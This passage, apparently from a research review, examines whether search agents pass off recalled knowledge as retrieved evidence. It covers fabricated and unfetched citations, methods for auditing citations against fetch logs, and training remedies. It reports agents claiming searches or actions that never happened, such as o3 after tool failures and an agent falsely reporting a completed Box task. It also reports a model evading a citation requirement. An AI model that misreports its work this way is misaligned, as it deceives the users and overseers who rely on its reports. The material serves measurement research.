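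A direction learned from questions about colours worked less well on other subjects. It closed only 9 percent of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57 percent for a direction learned on those questions. In tests with countries and US states, a direction learned on one set almost perfectly identified authoritative prompts in the other. Changing the activations along that direction at a single layer hardly affected the answers, so a model may not use a signal even when researchers can detect it.

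### When the document repeats what the model knows

In all these conflict experiments, the sources disagree, so the answer shows which one the model used. When a retrieved page repeats something the model already knows, as in the Berlin example, the answer is the same whichever source the model used. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked inside the model for signs of whether it had recalled the answer or read it.

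They took short Wikipedia passages, some of which the models had probably seen in their original training. For each passage, the model generated text once with the passage in its context and once without it. Yu and colleagues compared the model's internal states in the two runs, layer by layer:

shift at a layer = (state with the passage − state without it) · v

Each state is a long list of numbers, and v is the direction in which these differences vary most across passages. The dot stands for a product that reduces each difference to a single number, how far the passage moved the state in that direction. A simple classifier then used the shifts from 10 to 23 layers, together with some measures of the output, to guess whether the model had seen the passage in training.

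They report the results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen seen passage higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across nine models, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, while the best methods based on how predictable the passage was reached 0.55 to 0.60. Removing the output measures barely changed the average AUC, so nearly all the useful information came from the internal states.

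This doesn't show which source the model used. A model that saw a passage in training can still read it from the context, and one that never saw the passage may know its facts from elsewhere. Yu and colleagues say their method can't certify the source of an individual answer. They call the method a first step that would need tests where researchers know and control the source.

The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia versions dated before 20 March 2017, and the "unseen" ones from versions dated after 1 February 2018. But all nine models date from 2024, so they had probably seen many of the later passages too. If so, the classifier may partly have learned to separate older articles from newer ones. Yu and colleagues showed that the signal mostly remains when the two groups cover similar topics, but the dates still differ.

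The method also worked on a collection of books, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, but it failed on the MIMIR benchmark, where the AUC was 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues blame the way MIMIR divides its documents into those the model saw in training and those it didn't. The failure could also mean that the method needs the two groups to differ in some other way.

### Predictions for self-search models

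None of these studies tested a self-search model, and their results support different predictions about one. The findings on surprise suggest that self-search might help a model recognise its own text. Reinforcement learning strengthened this kind of recognition in OLMo-3, and self-search training often has the model continue from its own words. Real search results would then stand out as unfamiliar, which would fit the larger Llama model's difficulty with them. But the effect may be small, because self-search models have had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and the information mask keeps the invented results out of the training loss.

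A self-search model practises writing text that sounds like search results. If it relies on style to recognise its own writing, it may come to mistake what it recalls for retrieved text.

Even a model that could recognise its own text might not do so when it writes a citation. The haggis experiment suggests that models make some checks only when they have to give a verdict, and a search agent usually answers the user's question without having to give one.

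When recalled and real results conflict in the same transcript, a model would probably often favor the recalled ones. They tend to be direct and complete, while a real result may be cut off or only loosely relevant. One of the published self-search transcripts contains the opening "According to Wikipedia", which might lead the model to give its own recollection more weight, because naming a credible source makes a claim sound authoritative. However, Shih and colleagues tested claims that someone else had put in the prompt, so a model may respond differently to an attribution it has invented itself.

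The word-pair results suggest how errors could build up over a long task. The models tested had no self-search training and leaned towards answering "external". If a self-search model has the same bias, it would more often attribute its own recollections to a search than mistake search results for its own knowledge.

After self-search training, a model's memory could agree with a real page especially often, because the reward favours questions the model can answer from memory. When they agree, neither the answer nor the fetch log would show whether the model had used the page it cited.

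## Do deployed research agents cite pages they never fetched?

Google, OpenAI and other companies offer "deep research" agents, which run many searches for a single request and write a long report with links. Some of these links lead to pages that apparently never existed, so the agent can't have read them. It's harder to tell how many lead to real pages that the agent never opened, because outside researchers usually can't see a commercial agent's log of the pages it fetched.

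### Links to pages that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the links in reports from ten systems that had answered the same 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two were deep research agents, and the other eight were search-augmented models, which run a quick search and then answer.

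The researchers extracted every web address and requested each page. If the request failed, they counted the address as dead, unless the site had refused access, which usually means it blocks automated visitors. They then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, they classified the address as stale, because the page had once existed. If it had no copy, they classified the address as hallucinated.

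| System | Addresses per question | Hallucinated (%) | Stale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24.3 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 4.0 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
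| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

Together, the two deep research agents had a hallucination rate of 10.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight search-augmented models. But the difference comes entirely from Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any of OpenAI's four search-augmented models. The results therefore don't show that long research tasks generally lead to more invented addresses.

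The number of bad links may matter to a reader as much as the rate. At these rates, an average report from Google's agent contained about 15 addresses with no trace of ever having existed, and an average report from OpenAI's agent contained one or two.

The archive is incomplete, so this method counts a real page's address as hallucinated if the page disappeared before the archive saved it. Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that refused access. But when they opened a sample of such pages from another part of the study in a real browser, 99.7 percent of the sites were still working. Leaving these pages out therefore hides very few dead links, and the true hallucination rate could be higher or lower than the reported one.

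The four OpenAI search-augmented models gave about 110 dead addresses in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If the models had copied these addresses from search results, at least a few would probably be old pages that had since gone offline, with copies in the archive. Rao and colleagues suggest that the models wrote the addresses without relying on what they had retrieved. Extraction errors may also explain the dead addresses, because the researchers matched text that starts with "http", and an extra character at the end of a real address could have made it look invented.

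They also tested three newer models on questions from experts in 32 fields and found that 8.2 percent of about 168,000 addresses were dead. However, they took these addresses from the search tools' records of sources, not from the text of the answers. The search engines presumably supplied the addresses, so this figure probably measures mostly broken links in search results.

### Working links can also be unfetched

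An agent can cite a real page without opening it. For example, it might remember the address of Barbara Windsor's Wikipedia article and cite the article for a film role it also remembers. The link works and the page supports the claim, so checking the link would reveal nothing wrong. An agent might also cite a page after seeing only a short extract in search results. The fetch log would show that the search engine returned the page but the agent never opened it.

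Dead links seem to be rarer in newer systems. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, including 11 commercial ones. Between 94 and 100 percent of the commercial models' links worked. For GPT-5.4, one of 2,159 links failed. The questions and instructions differed from those in the study by Rao and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable.

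But the pages often failed to support the claims. Onweller and colleagues retrieved each cited page and had a language model judge whether it supported the sentence. For the commercial models, 81 to 96 percent of citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 39 to 77 percent led to one that supported the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest and GPT-5 Mini lowest.

Some of these failures may come from the scoring. If a passage had one citation at the end, the researchers' program applied it to all the preceding sentences without citations, including any that the model hadn't meant it to cover. The judge also failed a sentence whenever the judge was uncertain.

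Even a genuine failure doesn't show where the claim came from. It may have come from the model's training data, another page, or a misreading of the cited page. An unfetched citation can also pass the test if the page happens to support the claim. A low support score therefore doesn't measure how often an agent cites pages it never fetched.

Comparing each citation with the fetch log would directly measure how often agents cite pages they never fetched. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, made this comparison for three open-source research systems. They recorded the addresses each system retrieved, then removed citations to any other address before scoring the reports. But they used this step only to clean the data, and their main results don't include the number of citations removed.

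### Where citation errors enter a report

Hirsch and colleagues wanted to find out which step introduces citation errors. Research systems often divide the work among several agents. A searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher turns this material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Each agent receives mainly what the previous one passed on, which Hirsch and colleagues compare to a game of telephone.

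They started with sentences in the final report that needed a citation but had none that supported them. For each one, they checked whether the orchestrator had received the information and carried over its citations correctly. If it hadn't, they attributed the error to the orchestrator. Otherwise, they repeated the check on the agent that had supplied the information.

They distinguished four types of error:

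- In a hallucination, nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- With uncited input reliance, the agent received the information, but at least part of it had no citation.
- With uncited output, the information arrived with a citation, and the agent left it out.
- With insufficient citations, the agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

The table shows how the three systems did on 20 research questions.

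| System | Claims supported by their citations (%) | Errors traced to the orchestrator (%) | Errors that were hallucinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7 | 84.7 | about 31 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 52.6 | about 11 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 100 | 95 |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors were missing or incomplete citations. The systems had the information but lost the connection between the claim and its source. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of notes written by one of its own agents instead of web pages. This resembles self-search because the system cited its own writing as a source, but the cause here seems to be mixed-up labels.

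The hallucinations are closer to confusing memory with evidence. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly made up a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it. All its agents use a small open model from OpenAI. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the high rate of hallucination, but they didn't test the explanation by running the same system with a stronger model.

In another case, a searcher, itself a language model, made up a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator passed it on. The orchestrator received the claim as if it were a search result. A citation error can therefore start when one agent makes something up, even if every later agent copies its input correctly.

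The tracing method probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share of the errors. It works backward from the final report and stops at the first faulty step. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, they found mistakes in 70.8 percent of the researcher's sentences and 30.9 percent of the orchestrator's. The method also makes mistakes. On a sample of 50 sentences, its labels matched those of human annotators 76 percent of the time.

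### Reports of searches that never happened

An agent can also misrepresent its research without citing a page, for example by saying it looked something up when its search failed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's earlier o3 model "would sometimes make false claims about actions it had taken".

OpenAI tested this by giving models tasks that required a tool such as a web browser, then disabling the tool or making it return errors. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. In the browsing version of the test, o3 responded deceptively 61 percent of the time and GPT-5's reasoning model 11 percent.

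Much of the improvement probably comes from training, in which OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The test closely resembles those tasks, so the model may do less well when a search fails less obviously, for instance by returning an irrelevant page.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model fails to mention the missing tool in its final message. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without its standard instructions against deceptive behaviour, so both models may do better in its own products.

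These tests create failures on purpose, so they don't show how often users encounter false claims. To estimate that, OpenAI used an automated monitor to read the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of the GPT-5 model's. These figures cover many kinds of deception, and about a fifth of the monitor's flags in a validation test were false alarms.

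The only category in which GPT-5 did worse than o3 was choosing not to cite sources when its instructions required them. In many of these cases, it had no relevant source to cite, and making one up would have been worse for the reader than breaking the instruction. OpenAI later listed "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Evidently, requiring citations can lead a model to evade the requirement as well as to invent sources.

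When o3 supplied an answer after a failed search, it filled in the missing result from memory, as self-search training would be expected to encourage. But the same behaviour can have other causes. Gurram's experiments showed that a harness can produce it by accepting an answer before running the tool. OpenAI points to deceptive text in the original training data and to reinforcement learning that rewards a model for fooling an unreliable grader.

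### Rival causes

Language models invented references before they could search the web. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's scholarly references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. A research agent built on such a model could still invent references even with a search tool. It might also recall correct references to pages it never opened.

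Agents can also invent addresses by combining parts of real ones. For example, an agent might open two pages on a museum's website whose addresses each end in a painter's name, then write a third address with another painter's name, although the museum has no such page. Rao and colleagues suggest that this happens when agents combine material from many pages. They also suggest that OpenAI's agent may have a lower rate because its software restricts it to addresses it has visited. They couldn't check either idea without access to the companies' systems.

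Long research tasks might make it harder for agents to keep track of sources. Onweller and colleagues tested this by varying the limit on an agent's tool calls.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Accuracy fell for both models as the limit on calls rose, while more than 92 percent of their links still worked. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. That explanation fits Claude's gradual decline better than GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between two and ten calls, and ten calls shouldn't overwhelm a model that can process very long texts. An agent that searches more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

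Length can't explain all the invented addresses either. GPT-4o with search gave only about four addresses per answer, but nearly 9 percent of them were hallucinated.

Agents can also lose track of sources when they summarise pages. In MS-Agent, Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in only 0.9 percent of the sentences that summarised a single page. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the pages returned for a query together, and 62 percent of its sentences contained a mistake. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems use different models, but combining several pages would plausibly make it harder to attach each fact to the right one.

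Finally, training may reward reports for looking well sourced. Google's deep research agent had the highest rate of hallucinated web addresses in the study by Rao and colleagues, but one of the top scores for report quality. TrajectoryKit's reports scored close to MS-Agent's for quality, even though citations supported only 7.1 percent of their claims. If a company used such a quality score as a reward, training would do little to discourage false citations. User ratings might have the same weakness, since Ding and colleagues found that even random citations increased trust. However, none of these studies shows that a company trained its agent on such scores.

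### Could self-search be a cause?

All ten systems in Rao and colleagues' table came out before Fan and colleagues published SSRL in August 2025. SSRL itself therefore probably didn't cause those hallucinated addresses, although a company could have used a similar method earlier without publishing it.

Companies that deploy research agents don't disclose enough about training to show whether they used simulated search. OpenAI says it trained its deep research agent on "new browsing datasets created specifically for research use cases", and that the agent learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files. Clicking and scrolling suggest practice with real or saved pages, since a model that writes its own search results has nothing to click on. But the description doesn't rule out simulated search for part of the training.

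The system cards for newer models are even less specific about search. In its training summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think before they answer and to recognise their mistakes. It doesn't say there whether the search results in training came from the web, a stored collection or a language model.

In the published SSRL results, the models give short answers without references, so they have no citation rate to compare with those of deployed agents.

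## How can the confusion be measured?

An agent can get a right answer from recalled knowledge or from retrieved evidence, so counting right answers cannot show whether it confuses the two. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave search agents 557 questions and removed every passage containing the answer from the search results. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, still answered an average of 37 percent correctly. The models must have recalled these answers, but an accuracy score would count them the same as answers found by searching.

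Accuracy also gives a score of zero to both an agent that reports a failed search and one that makes up a result, as Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*.

It's fine for an agent to answer from memory, as long as it doesn't present the memory as something it retrieved. A test therefore has to compare the agent's statements about its sources with what it received.

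### Comparing a report with the fetch log

The most direct test uses the fetch log. For citations, the comparison is simple enough for a program. *Wayfinder* (2026), which describes a system that learns from an agent's citations where to search, uses this rule:

verified citations = documents the agent cited that also appear in the tool outputs

*Wayfinder*'s system discards all other citations. An audit would count them instead.

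Checking the claims takes more work. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, collects the text of every page an agent visited and checks whether the information in the finished document could have come from those pages. Ideally, the log also stores each page as the agent received it, because pages change and some block later visits. Hirsch and colleagues take their source texts from the log for this reason.

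An auditor can then sort the claims into three groups:

- Supported: a fetched text contains the claim.
- True but unfetched: no fetched text contains the claim, but a reliable outside source confirms it.
- Unsupported: no fetched text contains the claim, and the auditor can't confirm it elsewhere.

The agent probably recalled most of the true claims that it didn't fetch. An unsupported claim could be a false memory, a misreading or an invention, and it is usually impossible to tell which from the log.

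Two rates summarise the results:

unfetched citation rate = unfetched citations / all citations

recalled-as-retrieved rate = recalled claims presented as retrieved / all claims presented as retrieved

An agent presents a claim as retrieved if it adds a citation or uses a phrase such as "according to the city archive". If it writes "From memory, the bridge opened in 1932", the claim doesn't count toward the second rate, because the agent has disclosed its source.

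The second rate misses recalled claims that happen to agree with a fetched page. These may be common, because agents sometimes search for an answer they already have. Chandradevan and colleagues used an extra filter to remove passages that contained the answer but came from outside the main source articles. It removed passages in 27 to 36 percent of the Claude models' searches, compared with 18 to 24 percent for the Qwen models. They explain that Claude often searches for a tentative answer it already has. In normal use, such a search would find a supporting page, and the audit would count the claim as supported.

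*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) objects more broadly that today's logs record an agent's actions and references but not which evidence supports which claim. An auditor has to reconstruct these links, usually with a language model that makes its own mistakes.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an agent writes a report on the history of a bridge that contains 60 claims and 40 citations, and the agent presents 50 of the claims as retrieved.

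| Claims presented as retrieved | Number |
|---|---|
| Supported by a fetched text | 38 |
| True but not in any fetched text | 7 |
| Unsupported | 5 |

| Citations | Number |
|---|---|
| To pages the agent opened | 34 |
| To pages it saw only as a short extract in search results | 2 |
| To pages that do not appear in the log | 4 |

The unfetched citation rate is 4/40 (10 percent) if an extract counts as fetched, and 6/40 (15 percent) if the agent must have opened the page. Auditors should state which rule they use.

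The recalled-as-retrieved rate is 7/50, or 14 percent. If all five unsupported claims were false memories, it would be 12/50, or 24 percent.

The two rates measure different errors. Suppose three of the seven recalled claims cite pages missing from the log, and the other four cite pages the agent opened but that don't contain the claim. A program that deleted every citation to a page missing from the log would keep the other four. A fact-checker without the log could confirm all seven claims and might see nothing wrong.

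### Reports of actions that never happened

An agent can also misdescribe its research without citing anything. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, provide categories for such errors. They tested agents on office software and had a language model label 4,032 transcripts. These three categories are the most relevant here:

- Action hallucination: the agent says it did something that doesn't appear in the transcript.
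- Context hallucination: the agent refers to information that isn't in the transcript, the prompt or the tools' responses.
- Outcome hallucination: the agent says it completed the task although the evidence shows that it didn't.

They distinguish these from a state-tracking error, in which the agent forgets something that did happen.

In one transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub" in the file-storage service Box and add files to it. Box had introduced the programming interface for hubs in July 2025, after most of the tested models' training data ended. Without documentation, the model tried an unrelated feature and received empty values. It then reported that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result.

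In a research report, "I checked the museum's catalogue" would be an action hallucination if the log showed no visit to the catalogue. "The catalogue dates the painting to 1889" would be a context hallucination if the agent had received no text from the catalogue. The agent could have either recalled or invented the date, so an auditor would still need to check whether it is true.

Detailed categories can also be hard to apply consistently. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) used two language models as judges to sort 216 agent runs by type of behaviour, and the judges agreed on 67 percent. They agreed on 94 percent when they only had to compare the final answer with the known truth and label it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. It therefore seems better to have a program check actions against the log and leave only simple questions to a judge.

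### Empty, irrelevant and altered results

Researchers can control what the agent finds by changing the search results, then check whether it reports what it received. They do not have this control when they audit ordinary reports.

Chandradevan and colleagues ran each question with and without the passages that contained the answer. When the answer was missing, the tool returned irrelevant passages, an empty list or a message such as "No reliable results were found for this query." Only 257 of 2,837 questions from Natural Questions qualified, partly because the answer had to be easy to find in the full collection and absent from the top results after the source articles were removed.

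On average, two Qwen3 models responded that they didn't know the answer 23 percent of the time when given irrelevant passages and 97 percent of the time when given the message. Search-R1 almost never did so, even when its information block was empty. In 72 percent of its wrong answers after such messages, its reasoning included a finding it had never received. After four messages and no other results, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." This is true in *Hamlet*, so the model probably recalled it and described it as a finding.

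Search-R1's training didn't include self-search. Chandradevan and colleagues also didn't test the model before its search training, so their result doesn't show whether that training caused the habit.

These tests can also detect errors that have nothing to do with memory. When the agents received irrelevant passages, 65 percent of their wrong answers copied words from one of those passages. In *SilentProbe* (2026), when data services returned no rows for a query, one model answered from memory that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies", while another usually treated the empty result as proof that nothing existed. Only the first model might have confused memory with evidence, and only if it implied that the figure came from the service.

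Sethi and colleagues ruled out memory by asking about fictional records, such as the balance of a bank account that doesn't exist. They sorted responses into honest reports, refusals with a false excuse, answers with a warning, and fabrications. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never fabricated a value or gave a false excuse when the tool reported an error. It did one or the other 8.1 percent of the time when the tool returned an empty result, and 45.3 percent of the time when the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

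A model can't remember a fictional balance, so this test measures invention. To detect recall, researchers need facts that the model knows. They could, for example, take a page that says a famous bridge opened in 1932 and change the date to 1941 before the agent reads it. If the agent then writes "The page gives 1932", it has attributed its own memory to the page, whereas "The page gives 1941, but I recall 1932" correctly separates the two. Researchers couldn't detect this error with the original page, because the date on it would match the one the model remembers.

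### Questions about recent events

Researchers can also rule out memory by asking about events that happened after the model's training data ended. *RING* does this with a question set called News-2025. Its developers collected about 170,000 Chinese news articles from June and July 2025 and translated them into English with a language model. They then used GPT-5 to write 10,000 question-answer pairs based on a sample of the articles. The model they tested, Qwen3, was released before these events.

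Without access to the articles, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered about 7 percent of the questions correctly. Some of these answers were probably guesses, and some questions may have depended on older facts. Anyone using such a question set should therefore first test the model without search and remove the questions it can already answer.

The same agent could then write reports on older events and on recent ones of similar difficulty. If it presents a claim about a recent event as retrieved, but no fetched text contains the claim, it probably guessed or invented it. For older events, it could also have recalled the claim. The difference between the rates of these unsupported claims for older and recent events would give a rough estimate of how much memory contributes to them.

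These question sets go out of date. News-2025 would still suit the Llama and Qwen2.5 models from the SSRL experiments, because those models came out in 2024. A model whose training data includes the summer of 2025 needs newer articles.

### Asking the model where a claim came from

The easiest test is to ask the model afterwards whether it read or remembered each claim. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tried this with four models in *Context or Knowledge*. They gave each model a one-sentence document and a question, such as "What is the capital of France?" If the document gave Tokyo as the capital and the model answered "Tokyo", it usually said the answer came from the document. If the document was about something else and the model answered "Paris", it usually attributed the answer to its own knowledge.

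The researchers then edited the model's cache, the stored results of its earlier computations, after it had answered but before they asked about the source. Removing or replacing the stored data for the document never changed which source the model named. But when they replaced the stored data for the question and answer with data from a run that had the same wording but a different source, the model always named the other run's source. The model therefore seems to rely on information stored when it produced the answer, rather than checking the document again.

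This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues included only runs in which the model had named the expected source before any editing. When the document said "Paris", they expected the model to credit the document, although it could have answered from memory. A one-sentence document is also much easier to keep track of than a long series of searches.

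The timing of the question matters too. The models that Ranjan and colleagues tested were very good at recognising their own words when asked immediately, but much worse after a delay. Researchers should therefore ask at the same point in every task and compare the answers with the fetch log.

They should also score recalled and retrieved claims separately. In the bridge report, a model that always answered "retrieved" would correctly label the source of 38 of the 45 true claims, or 84 percent, without distinguishing recalled claims from retrieved ones. Identifying a claim's source from the model's internal states would avoid relying on its answers, but current methods can't do this reliably for a single claim.

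### A comparison that would isolate the cause

These tests can show that an agent confuses memory with evidence, but not that self-search training caused the confusion. In another illustrative design, researchers could test the cause by training three copies of one base model on the same questions, with the same reward, information mask and number of attempts. The copies would differ only in the source of the search results during training.

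| Group | Source of search results in training |
|---|---|
| Real search | A search engine |
| Second model | A separate language model |
| Self-search | The model in training |

Afterwards, all three copies and the untrained base model would use the same real search engine to write reports with citations. The harness would stop each model after every query and include page titles and addresses in the results for the models to cite.

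If only the self-search copy had higher error rates, the likely cause would be that it wrote its own search results. If the second-model copy did equally badly, the cause would more likely be practice with invented documents, whichever model wrote them. If all three copies did worse than the base model by the same amount, the source of the search results would probably not matter, and the outcome reward would be a more likely cause.

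The second model's results would need to be about as accurate as the self-search model's. A simulator like ZeroSearch's, which is given the correct answer, would provide its group with better documents to train with. Withholding the answer from the simulator would make the comparison fairer, but training might collapse, as it did when SSRL used a frozen copy of the model.

The experiment would also need enough data. Suppose the recalled-as-retrieved rate is 5 percent after real search and 10 percent after self-search. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

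n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent claims. Here, p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the result is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 claims per group. Comparing all three groups with each other, with a stricter threshold to allow for the extra comparisons, would raise this to about 580.

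Claims from the same report are not independent, because an agent that loses track of one source may well lose track of others. Researchers can allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per report and ρ measures how similar claims within a report are. With 20 claims per report and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group would need about 1,250 claims, or 63 reports, even for a single comparison between two groups.

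Sethi and colleagues reported a main rate of dishonest responses of 14.1 percent, based on 688 items from 16 subject areas. Items from the same area shared a tool and a question template, so the researchers accounted for this clustering by resampling whole areas to calculate the margin of error. The resulting range, from 8 to 21 percent, is more than twice as wide as it would be for 688 independent items.

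Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times in each group, because two training runs with identical settings can produce models that behave differently. Collecting more reports from a single model would not reveal this variation.

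## What keeps recalled and retrieved information apart?

Developers can try to reduce the confusion before anyone knows what causes it. They can change the transcript format or the training reward, or have the harness check the model's work. Nobody appears to have tried these remedies on a self-search model, so the evidence for them comes from other systems.

### Separate marks for memory and search

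The obvious remedy for SSRL's identical information blocks is to give recalled text its own tags. In *R1-Searcher++* (2025), a successor to R1-Searcher, the model splits a question into parts. For each part, it either answers from memory in a block labelled "internal" or writes a query in a block labelled "external", and the harness then inserts documents. The prompt instructs the model not to write the document tags itself.

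The reward supports this rule:

reward = format score + answer score + bonus for few searches

The format score is 0 if the transcript follows the rules and −2 if it doesn't, and one of the rules forbids writing document content without a search. The answer score is 1 for a right answer of at most ten words and 0 otherwise. The correct attempts that used the fewest searches get a bonus of up to 2. A model that invents a document and answers correctly therefore scores 2 points less than one that puts the same recollection in an internal block. In SSRL, by contrast, the wrong format lowers the reward by only 0.1, and the correct format has the model invent its search results.

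In one example, R1-Searcher++ was given the same question about Citibank and the president that appears in the SSRL transcripts. The model searched for the year Citibank was founded and then recalled the president in an internal block, so a reader can see which fact it retrieved and which it recalled.

According to a language model judge, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Searcher++ model answered 55.2 percent of questions correctly across four question sets, using 1.6 searches per question. R1-Searcher scored 52.9 percent with 2.3 searches per question, and Search-R1 scored 48.6 percent with 3.4. These results don't measure how often R1-Searcher++ put a fact in the right kind of block.

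A correctly labeled memory can also be false. In another example, the model had to say which of two American court cases came first, *Miller v. California* or *Gates v. Collier*. In a block correctly labeled as internal, it recalled 1968 as the year the Supreme Court decided *Miller*. The correct year is 1973, but the final answer, *Miller*, was right and would earn the full answer score.

Another part of the training removes information about sources. A second language model rewrites retrieved documents as reasoning from memory. Its prompt describes the documents as knowledge the model already has, and any hint that someone supplied them as a "critical failure". The search agent then learns to produce the rewritten reasoning from the question alone. If this works, the "internal" label is accurate in later use because the agent recalls the fact, but the agent has learned the fact without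 the name of the document it came from. The step helps accuracy, as the score on MuSiQue fell from 32.8 to 29.4 percent without it.

*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates memory from search more strictly by having the model choose between them once, before it starts on the question. The model first trains under two prompts, one for answering from memory and one for answering with a search engine. It then answers each training question several times from memory. If the share of correct answers reaches a set threshold, the question is labelled "yes", meaning that memory is enough, and otherwise "no". In a second stage, the model learns to reason about what it knows and predict the label.

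Lin and colleagues found that Search-R1 searched for every question, even though it could answer 27.6 percent of them from memory. AdaSearch addresses this by making far fewer unnecessary searches, with only a small loss of accuracy.

When an AdaSearch model answers from memory, it receives no documents, so the harness could label the whole answer as recalled. But the model can still combine a date it remembers with facts from a page it read after a search, and attribute both to the page.

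SSRL could easily mark the two separately. The model could write what it recalls in a memory block, leaving the information block for real results. But Fan and colleagues used one format for both so that they could later replace recalled text with real results. With separate marks, the model would finish training without having practised on an information block.

### Rewards for exact recall

The court case shows that a model can correctly label information as recalled and still recall it inaccurately. *RING* addresses this problem by training the model to memorise a known collection of documents and rewarding it for reproducing them accurately.

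The method duplicates part of the model's network. One copy keeps the original weights, and the other stores the news articles behind the News-2025 question set, which the developers cut into three-sentence passages with titles. The model then learns to write out a relevant passage before it answers, and reinforcement learning improves its choice of passage. Besides rewards for the format and the answer, it receives a search reward:

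search reward = a × title overlap + b × content overlap + c × exact match

The weights a, b and c set how much each part counts. Title overlap measures the longest unbroken stretch of text that the recalled title shares with the correct one, adjusted for length. Content overlap is the same measure for the passage. Exact match is 1 if the recalled text contains the reference passage word for word and 0 otherwise.

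RING uses literal matching because a comparison of meaning could reward passages that were similar but wrong. For example, "The bridge opened in 1923" is close in meaning to "The bridge opened in 1932". If the wrong year comes halfway through a passage, the longest matching stretch covers only about half the text, and the exact match score is 0. The partial rewards are less strict about errors near the end, so a passage that is perfect until a false date in its last few words would still have a content overlap close to 1.

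The table compares RING with two forms of ordinary retrieval on the News-2025 questions. It shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 8B model, English | 8B model, Chinese | 14B model, English | 14B model, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieved passage | 33.8 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| Best three of ten retrieved passages | 39.5 | 41.1 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| RING, no retrieval | 35.1 | 32.4 | 41.2 | 37.9 |

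RING did better than a single retrieved passage in three of the four comparisons but worse than the stronger retrieval method in three of four. RING's main advantage was speed. The 8-billion-parameter model began its answer after 0.4 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for the stronger retrieval method.

The search reward accounts for a modest part of RING's accuracy. The smaller model scored 32.2 percent in English with rewards for only the format and the answer, as in SSRL. Adding the search reward raised this to 35.1 percent. Checking what a model recalls therefore seems to improve its answers as well as its recall.

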